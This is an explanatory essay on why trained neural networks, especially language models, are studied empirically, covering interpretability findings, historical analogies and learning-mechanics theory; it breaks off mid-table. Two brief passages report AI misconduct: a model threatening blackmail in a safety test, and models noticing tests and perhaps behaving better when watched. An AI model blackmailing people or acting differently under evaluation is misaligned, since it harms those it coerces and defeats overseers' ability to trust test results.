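# Should AI systems be studied scientifically because they are not fully understood?

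## What designers specify and what training produces

Most of today's AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers by working through examples. People write the training procedure but not the numbers, and nobody can yet explain in full how the numbers in a large network produce what the system does. Many researchers conclude that trained networks should be studied as biologists study organisms or meteorologists study the weather, through observation, measurement and controlled experiment. Among those who disagree, some want a mathematical theory of training first, some hold that nothing important about the networks is unknown, and some see the lack of understanding as a reason to build a different kind of system or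 none at all.

### A network with two parameters

A very small network is enough to show where the designer's work stops. Take one unit with two inputs, x1 and x2. The unit multiplies each input by a number, called a weight, and adds the results:

output = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

The weights w1 and w2 are the network's parameters. Suppose someone wants the unit to return the average of its inputs. As in realistic cases, they have no formula to give it, only examples with the right answers. The weights start at arbitrary values, say 0.1 and 0.2. The first example has inputs 2 and 4, and the right answer is 3. The unit computes 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.0, which is 2 too low. A common measure of error is the square of the difference, here 4.

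The learning rule is the procedure that adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For squared error, calculus gives the direction of the adjustment, and the rule adds to each weight a small constant (0.01 here) times twice the shortfall times that weight's input. Here w1 rises by 0.01 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 0.08, to 0.18, and w2 rises by 0.01 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 0.16, to 0.36. The weight on the larger input changes more because it has more influence on the output. After this one training step, the unit returns 0.18 × 2 + 0.36 × 4 = 1.8 for the same example, and the squared error has dropped from 4 to 1.44. After many steps on varied pairs of numbers, both weights settle near 0.5.

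The trained unit now computes averages. Its designer chose the form of the unit, the examples, the measure of error and the learning rule. Training produced the two values of 0.5, which make the unit halve each input and add the results. Nobody programmed this method, which is called the unit's learned algorithm. In this case, anyone can work it out from the two values.

### From two parameters to a trillion

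Larger networks arrange units in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. Each unit usually applies a simple non-linear step to its sum, such as turning negative totals into zero. Without this step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. They differ from input to input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

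The code that people write can be short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a miniature GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT. He regards the file as the full algorithmic content of such a model and everything else as efficiency. According to the Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of his post, the network has 4,192 parameters and is trained for 1,000 steps on a list of 32,000 names to predict each next character. The error falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. It is calculated from the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct character. Blind guessing among 27 characters would give an error of 3.3, and 2.37 is roughly equivalent to guessing among 11.

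A large language model starts with random parameter values because researchers have no idea how to choose good ones in advance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The model then predicts the next word in a snippet of text, trillions of times, and after each attempt a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly towards the right answer. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then refine the model by training it on chosen examples, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as correct mathematics. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications.

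| | The averaging unit | A large language model |
|---|---|---|
| **People choose** | | |
| Architecture | one unit, two inputs | usually a transformer, a layered design in which the network weighs the relevance of each part of its input |
| Data | pairs of numbers and their averages | text from across the internet, then chosen examples and rated or checkable answers |
| Objective | small squared error | high probability for the actual next word, then high reward |
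| Learning rule | small steps that reduce the error | more elaborate versions of the same steps |
| **Training produces** | | |
| Parameters | 2 | billions or trillions |
| Learned algorithm | halve each input and add | known only in fragments |

Designers have a good deal of influence over the outcome, because they choose what goes into training and keep or correct the results. However, they do not write the steps by which the finished model turns a question into an answer. Researchers with access to a model can print every parameter and record every activation, but as Quanta Magazine observes, these numbers do not amount to an explanation or let anyone predict the response to a new prompt.

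### Three descriptions of a chess program

In 1982, the computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any system that processes information at three levels: the problem it solves (the computational level), the representations and procedure it uses to solve that problem (the algorithmic level), and the physical or numerical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level).

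A programmer who writes a chess program by hand knows, or can look up, how to describe it at three levels. At the computational level, the program chooses moves that tend to win. At the algorithmic level, it lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, and its own replies to those. It then scores the positions it reaches and picks the move with the best guaranteed score. At the implementation level, it is lines of code and currents in a chip.

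Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to language models and find that the computational level is the best understood, because people define the training objective explicitly. The parameters and activations can also be inspected, at least by those who have the model. But training produces the algorithms, so a description at the middle, algorithmic level is missing.

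A model's algorithm is known in the sense that we know the sequence of multiplications and additions it performs. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats this description as true but trivial, because it leaves out what the numbers represent and what procedure the arithmetic amounts to.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines hand-written search code with a trained network that can propose a move on its own from a single pass over the board. No one programmed the network to consider future moves, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that it does. The researchers used puzzles that are hard to judge without thinking ahead. When they intervened on the network's activations, those belonging to the squares of later moves had an unusually large effect on its choice. They also found components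 that carry information from the squares of later moves back to the squares of earlier ones. A simple classifier trained on the activations could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line. Because the classifier shows only that the information is present, the evidence that the network uses it comes from the interventions.

Researchers have therefore recovered part of the missing description, though it is complicated. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and weigh alternative lines, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned preferences for certain moves can override the look-ahead, so someone who knew only that Leela looks ahead would sometimes predict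 the wrong move.

Interpretability is research on what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of it that explains a model's behaviour through its internal parts and their causal roles, as Jenner and colleagues did when they altered Leela's activations. Behavioural evaluation studies a model through its outputs alone, for example by giving Leela chess positions and recording its moves.

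### What developers and researchers say they do not know

The people who build the largest models openly acknowledge this gap. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can tell at a precise level why it picks certain words over others, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features (patterns in the activations that stand for something) in one medium-sized model, but he believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

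OpenAI gives much the same account in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." The technical paper on that work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), states that "we still understand very little about how they work". In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Claude had threatened to blackmail an engineer in a safety test with fictional emails, and that Anthropic could not fully explain why. By September 2026, according to a later edition of *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading laboratory had a team assigned to work out what its own AI was doing. That edition also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". His remark, which often appears alongside the others, concerns AI's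 effects on the world, and these could remain uncertain even to someone who knew every internal step of a model.

Companies have reasons to talk this way. Amodei was recruiting for interpretability research, and an air of mystery may help sell a product. But the same judgement also comes from outside those companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the inner workings of models "poorly understood". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability written mostly by university researchers, with some from AI companies, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The admission would also be easy to refute if it were false, since anyone who knew the steps could publish them.

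Developers have a mixed record of predicting, as distinct from explaining, what training produces. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, reports that OpenAI used small models, which together used about 0.1% of GPT-4's computing power, to forecast GPT-4's average error at predicting text. But average error doesn't measure skill at a particular task. GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples was discovered only after training, and its ability to reason step by step only months after its release. The 2026 Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly, still describes the way models gain capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

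### The argument, step by step

From this background the case for empirical study runs as follows.

1. For most behaviours of a large trained model, nobody can say by which internal steps they arise, or predict them reliably in new situations.
2. The model has regularities that observation and experiment can find.
3. Knowing those regularities is worth what it costs to find them.

Therefore, people should study trained models empirically.

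Premise 1, that nobody understands these systems, is not enough to show that somebody should study them, though people often argue as if it were. Nobody knows why the thousandth parameter of Karpathy's name-predicting network ended at its exact value. An experimenter could probably find out by rerunning the training with small changes, but the answer would interest no one, because another random start would have given another value. Much that is unknown is like this, and premise 3 excludes it. Premise 2 excludes a different case. Nobody knows next week's lottery numbers, and they matter a great deal to ticket holders, but studying past draws will not reveal a pattern in a fair lottery.

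There is decent evidence that a trained model's behavior can be partly predicted from how it was trained. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others, who reasoned that because language models learn by predicting likely text, they should do better when the correct answer is a common string of words or digits, even on tasks where that ought to make no difference. Tests supported this. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. Nobody designed that weakness, and a cheap experiment revealed it. Theory deserves some of the credit, since the researchers worked out what to test by reasoning about the training objective.

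Premise 3 is harder to settle because it requires weighing the benefits of study against the effort involved and what else that effort could achieve. Amodei thinks the study is worthwhile for mostly practical reasons. It could find dangerous tendencies before they do harm, and it could open up uses such as mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations. Barez and colleagues add curiosity and the chance of learning something from a model that has found a solution its developers never anticipated. They also acknowledge that mechanistic work takes computing power and researchers' time, and they describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as "largely untested".

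The rival views dispute the argument at different points. Those who hold that trained models are already understood reject premise 1, because they think the architecture, the data and the objective explain everything that needs explaining. Those who want theory to come first accept that the models are not understood but qualify premise 2, because they doubt that experiments without a theory will identify regularities that hold beyond the models tested. Critics of the present methods also question premise 2, asking whether what researchers report finding is really there. Those who would build differently, or not build, can grant both premises and reject premise 3, because they think the effort would be better spent on systems that people can understand from the start, or that the risk is too great to run while the study goes on. The AI companies told Axios in 2025 that one need not fully understand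 a technology to tame or trust it. If they are right, premise 3 is also somewhat less urgent.

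## The case for studying trained models as scientists study nature

Philosophers of science have long asked whether a piece of knowledge is worth the money and time needed to get it. Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who measured gravity for the US Coast Survey, worked out an answer in 1879. A scientist with limited money and time and several open questions should spend the next dollar on the question where it reduces error most usefully. The money is divided correctly when the last dollar spent on each question brings the same benefit.

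This rule favours new subjects, because early work takes less effort and yields more. For example, when a scientist averages repeated measurements, the random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as many measurements. Starting from one measurement, the first halving takes 3 extra measurements, the second 12 and the third 48, and the later halvings usually matter less to anyone who uses the result. Peirce's example came from chemistry. William Wollaston had made important discoveries early in the nineteenth century with a few test tubes on a tea tray, and Peirce thought that a thousand well-equipped chemists of the 1870s could not match them.

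Under Peirce's rule, ignorance is a reason to investigate when a cheap experiment could reduce it and the result would change what somebody does. The letter-counting test of GPT-4 meets both conditions, since it took only short prompts and gave users a reason to check the model's counts. The rule supports experiments on trained models until the money would do more good elsewhere, such as in mathematical theory or the design of other systems.

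In 1901 Peirce added that a guess that takes little effort to test deserves an early trial even if it is unlikely, because researchers can quickly rule it out and move on to others. He also recommended splitting a large guess into small ones, as players of Twenty Questions do. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one object among about a million. This advice suits trained models unusually well, because a researcher who has the parameters can often test a small guess in seconds by changing one part of the model and running it again.

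### From written programs to trained ones

Scientists argued for an empirical approach to computing long before anyone trained a large language model. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, made the case in their lecture for the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) compares the subject to astronomy, economics and geology, which also rely on observation that does not fit the usual picture of a laboratory. In their view, every new program is an experiment, and its behaviour gives clues to an answer that nobody could have had in advance.

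Newell and Simon described the kind of result to hope for, which they called a law of qualitative structure. An example is the cell doctrine in biology, which states that all living organisms are built from cells. It is short and vague, and it does not mention what a cell contains, but biologists learned from it what to look for. The germ theory of disease has many exceptions but was just as valuable. Newell and Simon proposed a law of this kind for intelligence: any system capable of general intelligent action will turn out, when analyzed, to store and manipulate symbols. They offered it as a hypothesis that evidence could refute.

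Newell and Simon said that programs are not black boxes, because people designed them and can open them up. If a theorem prover failed, a few runs and a look at the code would reveal the flaw, so nobody needed to build a hundred copies and compare them statistically. A researcher who opens a trained model finds parameters instead of readable instructions. Their lecture's argument for experiment therefore applies more strongly to trained models than to the programs of 1975, but their confidence that inspection will quickly explain a result does not carry over.

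Langley (1988) extended the argument to learning programs in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, an editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*. He observed that most learning algorithms were too complex for formal analysis, which left experiment as the natural alternative. In an experiment, as he defined it, the researcher changes one factor, holds the others constant and measures the effect on performance, so a single successful run is not enough. Psychologists can rarely separate nature from nurture, but a machine learning researcher can run two learning methods on the same data, or one method on two sets of data. The researcher can also remove a component and measure what the system loses. Langley called this a lesion, after the neuroscientists' practice of cutting out a region of the brain to learn what it does, and it is now called ablation.

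He insisted on comparisons that show how good a score is. If 90% of the examples belong to one category, a program that always picks that category is right 90% of the time, so a learner that reaches 91% has achieved little. If 30% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect learner will agree with only 70% of them, and a score of 69% is excellent. Modern networks need repeated runs and statistical tests more often than he expected. He thought full control over the system would usually make them unnecessary, but these networks start from random parameters, so two runs of the same code can produce different models. The largest networks, however, cost too much to train several times.

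Machine learning researchers did take up experiments, but mostly to show that new methods scored better than old ones. Iyad Rahwan, then at MIT, wondered why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms, and proposed a broader programme. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he gathered 22 colleagues from fields as different as economics, anthropology and evolutionary biology. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) argued that the engineers who build AI systems mostly check whether the systems work as intended, and are rarely trained in the methods behavioural scientists use to find out what else a creature does.

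They borrowed their framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding the scientific study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen held that a full explanation of a behaviour answers four questions. The table applies them to a bird's song and to a chatbot habit that became familiar after the article appeared. The answers given for the chatbot habit are the likely ones.

| Question | A bird's song | A chatbot that flatters its users |
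|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what produces the behaviour now? | nerves, muscles and the vocal organ | the user's message, the parameters and the activations |
| Development: how did this individual acquire it? | listening to adult birds | training on text, then on answers that people rated highly |
| Function: what keeps the behaviour common? | success in attracting mates and holding territory | customers who like flattery and come back |
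| Evolution: what earlier history shaped it? | the voices of ancestral species | data, code and training recipes from earlier models |

A complete reading of the parameters would answer only the question about mechanism. The other questions require training records, evidence about customers and companies, and the history of earlier systems. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of websites that promote whatever holds their users' attention. Such sites may spread because they earn more than their rivals, which inspecting the ranking algorithm would not reveal. They also admit that the comparison with animals has limits. An animal inherits its traits once, from two parents, whereas software is designed for a purpose, and an update can spread a change from one driverless car to millions of others overnight.

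### Describing the behaviour before explaining it

Animal researchers begin by listing what an animal does. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, say that language model researchers have largely skipped this step. Test scores can't replace it, because they measure how well a model performs without showing what it does to get there, just as a record of a bicycle's speed doesn't show how its gears work. For example, users of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could get a summary of an article by adding "TL;DR" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") at the end. No existing test would have revealed this. People noticed it by reading the model's output, and only then measured it.

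Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output from its input, such as whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. They measure how much the rule explains as a reduction in uncertainty:

information from the rule = H(output) − H(output, given the rule)

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model answers yes to half of a long list of questions and no to the rest. Without a rule for predicting the answers, each one has one bit of uncertainty. A rule that correctly predicts 90% of the yeses and 90% of the noes reduces that uncertainty by 0.53 bits, to 0.47.

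A complete copy of the model would predict every answer but explain nothing. Holtzman and colleagues exclude such empty explanations by penalizing each rule for its length. The best rule has the smallest sum of length and remaining uncertainty, with the uncertainty weighted by a constant. This gives empirical researchers a definite aim, which is to find short rules that predict a lot. It also shows a weakness of simply collecting observations, since a list of a thousand separate quirks may be too long to count as an explanation.

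They argue more broadly that language models are complex systems, like the ocean or a brain. People know the rules for the parts of such a system fairly well, but the whole shows patterns that are hard to predict from the parts. Physicists know a great deal about a single water molecule, but a description of one molecule does not include waves. Likewise, no one could tell from the arithmetic of a single unit that the network will copy names from its prompt. Scientists who work on complex systems study the large patterns directly and then look for how they connect to the parts.

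### Opening the model

Rahwan and Holtzman both start from outside the model. Chris Olah, who led the interpretability team at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic, argued for a natural science of its internals. Few researchers took this idea seriously at first, and Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could make sense of a network's internals. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying a network somewhat as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that evidence can prove false.

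They mainly studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In an early layer they found a family of units that respond to curves, each to a different orientation. A label like "curve detector" is easy to get wrong, so they tested it in several ways. They collected the photographs that activated each unit most. They drew artificial curves and confirmed that the units responded to these and hardly at all to straight lines. When they rotated an image, one unit's activation gradually fell while that of its neighbour in the family rose. They also examined the parameters that connect the units to earlier layers and found larger values arranged in the shape of a curve. Finally, they built a replacement by setting its parameters by hand, based on their account of how the detector works, and it behaved much like the original.

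The handmade replacement is the most demanding of these tests, because a mistaken account of the parameters would probably have produced a unit that did something else. Some units that nobody had predicted respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues also found a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have nothing obvious in common. Such units are common, and they make it much harder to extend the method from a few parts to the whole network.

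A claim about a small circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that carries out one computation, makes a definite prediction about what will change if someone edits the parameters, but it is much narrower than what people want to know about a model. Olah and colleagues hoped that statements about a model's behaviour could eventually be broken down into statements about circuits, though in 2020 they had little evidence that this would work for a whole network. They defended the approach by comparing it to early work with the microscope. Scientists had made little use of the microscope for about fifty years when Robert Hooke published his drawings in 1665, including the first picture of a cell. Those drawings changed biology even though they contained no theory.

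In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he describes as a rough note, Olah compares researchers like himself to early anatomists performing the first dissections on an alien kind of organism, and warns readers to treat the comparison with caution. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, he likens a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, the unreadable form in which most software reaches its users, and interpretability to working out what such a program does. An engineer studying a compiled program can hope to recover something close to the readable version it came from, with its names and comments, but an organism never had such a version. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* took its title from the biological comparison, the more cautious of the two.

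### From copying to a mechanism

Holtzman and colleagues trace the best-known success of this programme to 2019, when Al-Rfou and others observed that transformer language models were good at copying from their own input. A model could correctly reuse a name from earlier in a text even if the name had never appeared in its training data. The transformer's inventors had designed it to run efficiently on parallel hardware, not to copy. In earlier networks, engineers who wanted copying had built a special component for it.

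Researchers at Anthropic then looked for the cause inside small transformers, and in 2021 they described a mechanism they named the induction head. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. At each position it computes a query, a list of numbers that works like a search term. Every position up to that point has a key, which works like a label. When the query matches a key, the head fetches information from that key's position and adds it to the activations at the current one.

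In the string A B C D A, each letter stands for a word. The model uses two attention heads in successive layers to predict the next word.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | A | B | C | D | A |
| Note added by the head in the earlier layer | none | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" | "after D" |
| Match with the later head's query, "after A" | no | yes | no | no | no |

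1. The head in the earlier layer always fetches from the position just before. At position 2 it finds A, and it adds to the activations there the information that this word follows an A. It does the same at every other position.
2. At position 5 the current word is A. The head in the later layer, which is the induction head proper, turns this into a query for a position that carries the note "after A".
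3. Position 2 matches. The induction head fetches the word at that position, which is B.
4. The head raises the probability of B as the next word, and the model predicts A B C D A B.

The explanation makes predictions that someone could check without having seen the original evidence. The mechanism needs two layers, because the notes must be in place before the second head can search them, so a one-layer transformer should lack it. It doesn't depend on particular letters, so it should also work on random strings that were not in the model's training data. Both predictions held in the small models. In 2022 Olsson and others at Anthropic added evidence from training. Over a fairly short stretch early in training, models with two or more layers became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and induction heads formed during the same stretch. When the researchers altered the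 architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models showed the same rapid improvement. When they removed the heads from small models, most of the improvement disappeared.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. They had suggested that induction heads might account for most of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Removing function vector heads impaired learning from a few examples more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Experiments have thus supported the basic account of how an induction head continues A B … A, while correcting the broader claim about its importance. By Peirce's standard, the researchers chose well in starting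 with models small enough to test easily and decisively.

### Alchemy and steam engines

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google used an award speech at NIPS, then the largest machine learning conference, to complain that the field had become alchemy. Alchemists had advanced metallurgy, dyes and glass, he said, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He accepted methods without solid foundations in a photo-sharing service, but worried about them in systems that affect health care or public debate.

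One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training and makes many networks learn faster. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", their name for the way each layer's inputs keep changing while earlier layers learn. Practitioners repeated this explanation, but Rahimi knew of no evidence for it. He wanted researchers to run simple experiments and prove simple theorems, then use them as building blocks for understanding complicated systems.

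Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied publicly within days, calling the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding was good, but said that new methods had nearly always come before the theory that explained them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also considered the charge dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, and he blamed the same reluctance to use methods without theoretical guarantees.

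Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less about experiments than their words suggest. Rahimi objected to building without study, and he asked for experiments as much as for theorems. In 2018 Santurkar and others at MIT ran the kind of experiment he had in mind. They added random shifts to the inputs of layers after batch normalisation, and the networks still trained about as well as before. This fairly simple experiment showed that the popular explanation, that batch normalisation helps by keeping the distribution of layer inputs stable, was probably wrong.

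LeCun's examples show that people can build useful things without a theory. Supporting the empirical programme requires stronger historical examples, in which careful measurement without a theory produced reliable knowledge. The standard parallels contain such examples, but not in the parts of the history that LeCun cited.

Measurement brought large improvements to the steam engine before thermodynamics took its lasting form. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson put the subject into its lasting form around 1850. In the 1760s James Watt found by experiment that a model of Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder after every stroke, so he added a separate condenser to keep the cylinder hot. He could draw on some science, since Joseph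 Black was working on heat at the same university. From 1811 the mines of Cornwall published monthly figures for how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. Engineers compared designs, and by the 1840s the average engine did roughly three times as much work with the same fuel.

Carnot still complained in 1824 that people were improving engines almost at random. His theory set a limit on the efficiency of every heat engine, which the Cornish tables could not do. In its modern form, the limit is 1 minus the ratio of the cold temperature to the hot one, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. No one could have learned from a table of results for one kind of engine whether 30% was possible. The history of steam therefore supports both the experimenters and those who now want theory, including the physicists and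 mathematicians working on what they call learning mechanics.

Boilers exploded often on American steamboats, and in the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why. The investigators heated boilers under controlled conditions and tested safety valves and the strength of the metal. They rejected a popular belief that the water was breaking up into explosive gas. Their experiments gave useful answers without a finished theory of heat, but using those answers took political will. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and an effective one only in 1852, and people kept dying in the meantime.

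The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift they expected from published figures, so that autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes. They flew in December 1903. Their empirical work was excellent, but the claim that the aeroplane came before aerodynamics is only narrowly true. Martin Kutta published a way to calculate lift in 1902, Ludwig Prandtl explained the behaviour of air close to a surface in 1904, and Nikolai Joukowski independently reached a result similar to Kutta's in 1906. The Wrights used none of this, and theory caught up within a few years.

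Physicists knew the basic equations of fluid motion by the 1840s but could not solve them for a wing. If they left out friction, they got the absurd result that a body moving steadily through a fluid meets no resistance, as d'Alembert had noticed in 1752. Researchers who have a trained model's exact arithmetic are in a similar position.

William Morton demonstrated ether as an anaesthetic in a Boston hospital in October 1846, and doctors still do not agree on exactly how general anaesthetics remove consciousness. This case is closer to AI than the others in one way, because doctors began using anaesthetics on patients almost at once, without knowing how they worked. Deaths followed, beginning with a fifteen-year-old patient under chloroform in January 1848. John Snow, a London doctor, studied how much vapour air holds at different temperatures, built inhalers that controlled the dose, and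 described the stages of anaesthesia. Work of this sort made anaesthesia much safer, even though doctors had not agreed on a mechanism.

The history of anaesthesia also shows how experimenters can misinterpret a correlation. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the strength of an anaesthetic closely follows how well it dissolves in oil. For decades, most researchers took this as evidence that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics inhibit a firefly protein with no fat present, and that their strength follows the same pattern. The correlation was real and useful for prediction, but the mechanism researchers inferred from it was probably wrong. Researchers who find a correlation between a model's behaviour and one of its internal parts could make the same mistake. Neuroscientists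 had a related problem when they applied their methods to a microprocessor whose workings engineers already understood.

These cases are all successes, but a fair list would also include alchemy, since alchemists experimented for well over a thousand years and never made gold. Much of their trouble was that they often kept recipes secret or wrote them in code, and seldom measured consistently, so others could not check or build on their results. The Cornish engineers and Snow published their measurements. History therefore offers decent support for experimenting without a theory when the work is open and quantitative, but it doesn't support tinkering in general.

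### Easy to examine, quick to disappear

In some respects trained models are far better subjects than engines, wings or patients. Researchers can store every parameter and activation exactly. They can repeat an experiment and get the same result, if they fix the random choices and avoid the small differences that arise in fast parallel arithmetic. They can also damage a copy and keep the original. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that these models are the easiest complex systems to study, and certainly easier than the brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, another of Olah's notes, points out that a neuroscientist records from a limited number of cells, which tire, through noisy instruments, while a researcher studying networks can record every unit's response to millions of inputs and return to the same units the next day.

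Most of these advantages depend on having a copy of the model. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's servers cannot record activations or change parameters, and they cannot be certain that they are testing the same model as last month. Publishing a finding about a commercial model can also make the finding false. Holtzman and colleagues point out that companies often correct an embarrassing behaviour soon after somebody reports it, sometimes without announcing the change.

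They also list the absence of observer effects as an advantage, because a model gives the same response to the same input whatever the experimenter intends. This is still literally true, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2023. Test scenarios rarely look just like real use, and recent models can notice the difference. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during a test that it suspected it was being tested. A model that detects tests may behave better in them than elsewhere, so experimenters now have to check whether the scenario gives itself away. Researchers have long had to do this when studying animals and people, though not when testing steam engines.

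The more serious difference is that the objects of study do not last. Companies replace their leading models within months, and architectures can go out of use too. Carnot's limit applies even to engines that nobody had imagined in 1824, but an explanation of one architecture may not apply to the next. Holtzman and colleagues imagine a laboratory releasing a "Newformer" that outperforms every transformer and shares none of its internal design. Explanations that refer to attention heads would not apply to it. The researchers add that something similar has already happened. Before transformers, the field spent years working on a type of network called the LSTM, then moved on without a general account of how LSTM language models worked.

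How much this matters depends on whether different networks arrive at similar solutions. Olah and colleagues found both curve detectors and the units for fine and coarse detail in four image networks with different designs. In his later note, Olah compares this to convergent evolution, such as bats and dolphins developing echolocation separately. The team admitted that the evidence in 2020 was anecdotal, and it covered only simple visual features. If the pattern is general, researchers can build a catalogue that remains useful from one model to the next. Otherwise, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "hope they stop changing every year".

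Copying shows that what models learn to do may outlast the mechanisms they use to do it. LSTMs could also copy words from earlier in a text, but they lack the transformer's kind of attention heads, so they must have used a different mechanism. Induction heads have remained relevant since 2021 largely because transformers are still in use. A successor trained on human text would almost certainly have to copy names too, so a researcher could start by looking for a copying mechanism, though without knowing where to find it.

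## The case for seeking laws of training first

LSTMs and transformers copy words by different mechanisms, but researchers trained both in the same basic way, by adjusting parameters in small steps to reduce an error. Researchers who want findings that outlast a particular architecture therefore have a reason to study training before they study trained networks. Another reason, which Lillicrap and Kording (2019) gave in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, is that training is far simpler than the networks it produces. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights.

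Lillicrap and Kording trace this contrast to where the information comes from. The code contains an architecture, a measure of error and a learning rule, each of which fits into a few equations. Most of the information in the weights comes from the world, and much of it consists of particular facts. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often carry them, and that the one in a famous song is red. No principle yields these facts, so a short description cannot replace the weights of a network that has learned them. By contrast, three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, although 255,168 different games are possible. Writers of instructional books have tried to reduce good Go play to a few rules, largely without success.

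Proponents of seeking laws of training first assume that people understand only what they can state compactly. They conclude that neuroscientists, too, should ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. The induction head is a partial counterexample because it is a compact procedure inside a trained model. A trained network apparently contains some short procedures along with many details that can't be stated compactly.

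The argument also has a gap about training. People can read the training code but, as with the early equations of fluid motion, they cannot tell from it what will happen. They know that the code reduces the error in small steps, but not how low the error will go or what the network will learn first.

### From a recipe to a mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) claims that a science that answers such questions is taking shape, and calls it learning mechanics. It would use the architecture, data, objective and learning rule to predict the course of training, the final performance and the coarse properties of the parameters and activations. It would deliberately leave out most details, because a description as detailed as the system itself would be no use.

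Supporters of seeking laws of training first argue that training is hard to understand because it is complex, even though all of it can be observed. Scientists usually have to infer a system's equations from observations, but people wrote the equations of training and can record every parameter at every step. But nobody can solve those equations for billions of interacting parameters and for data whose structure nobody has found a simple way to describe. Physicists faced a similar problem with gases and solved it by predicting pressure and temperature instead of following each molecule.

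Lillicrap and Kording had already questioned the comparison with a gas. Gas atoms are interchangeable and retain little of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The same doubt applies to a trained network, where swapping a curve detector for a cat detector would spoil the network's output. A few temperature-like quantities are therefore unlikely to explain how a network plays Go. Averages over the whole network might still follow laws, and Simon and colleagues mostly look for these. They group their evidence under five headings.

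| Evidence | Example | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
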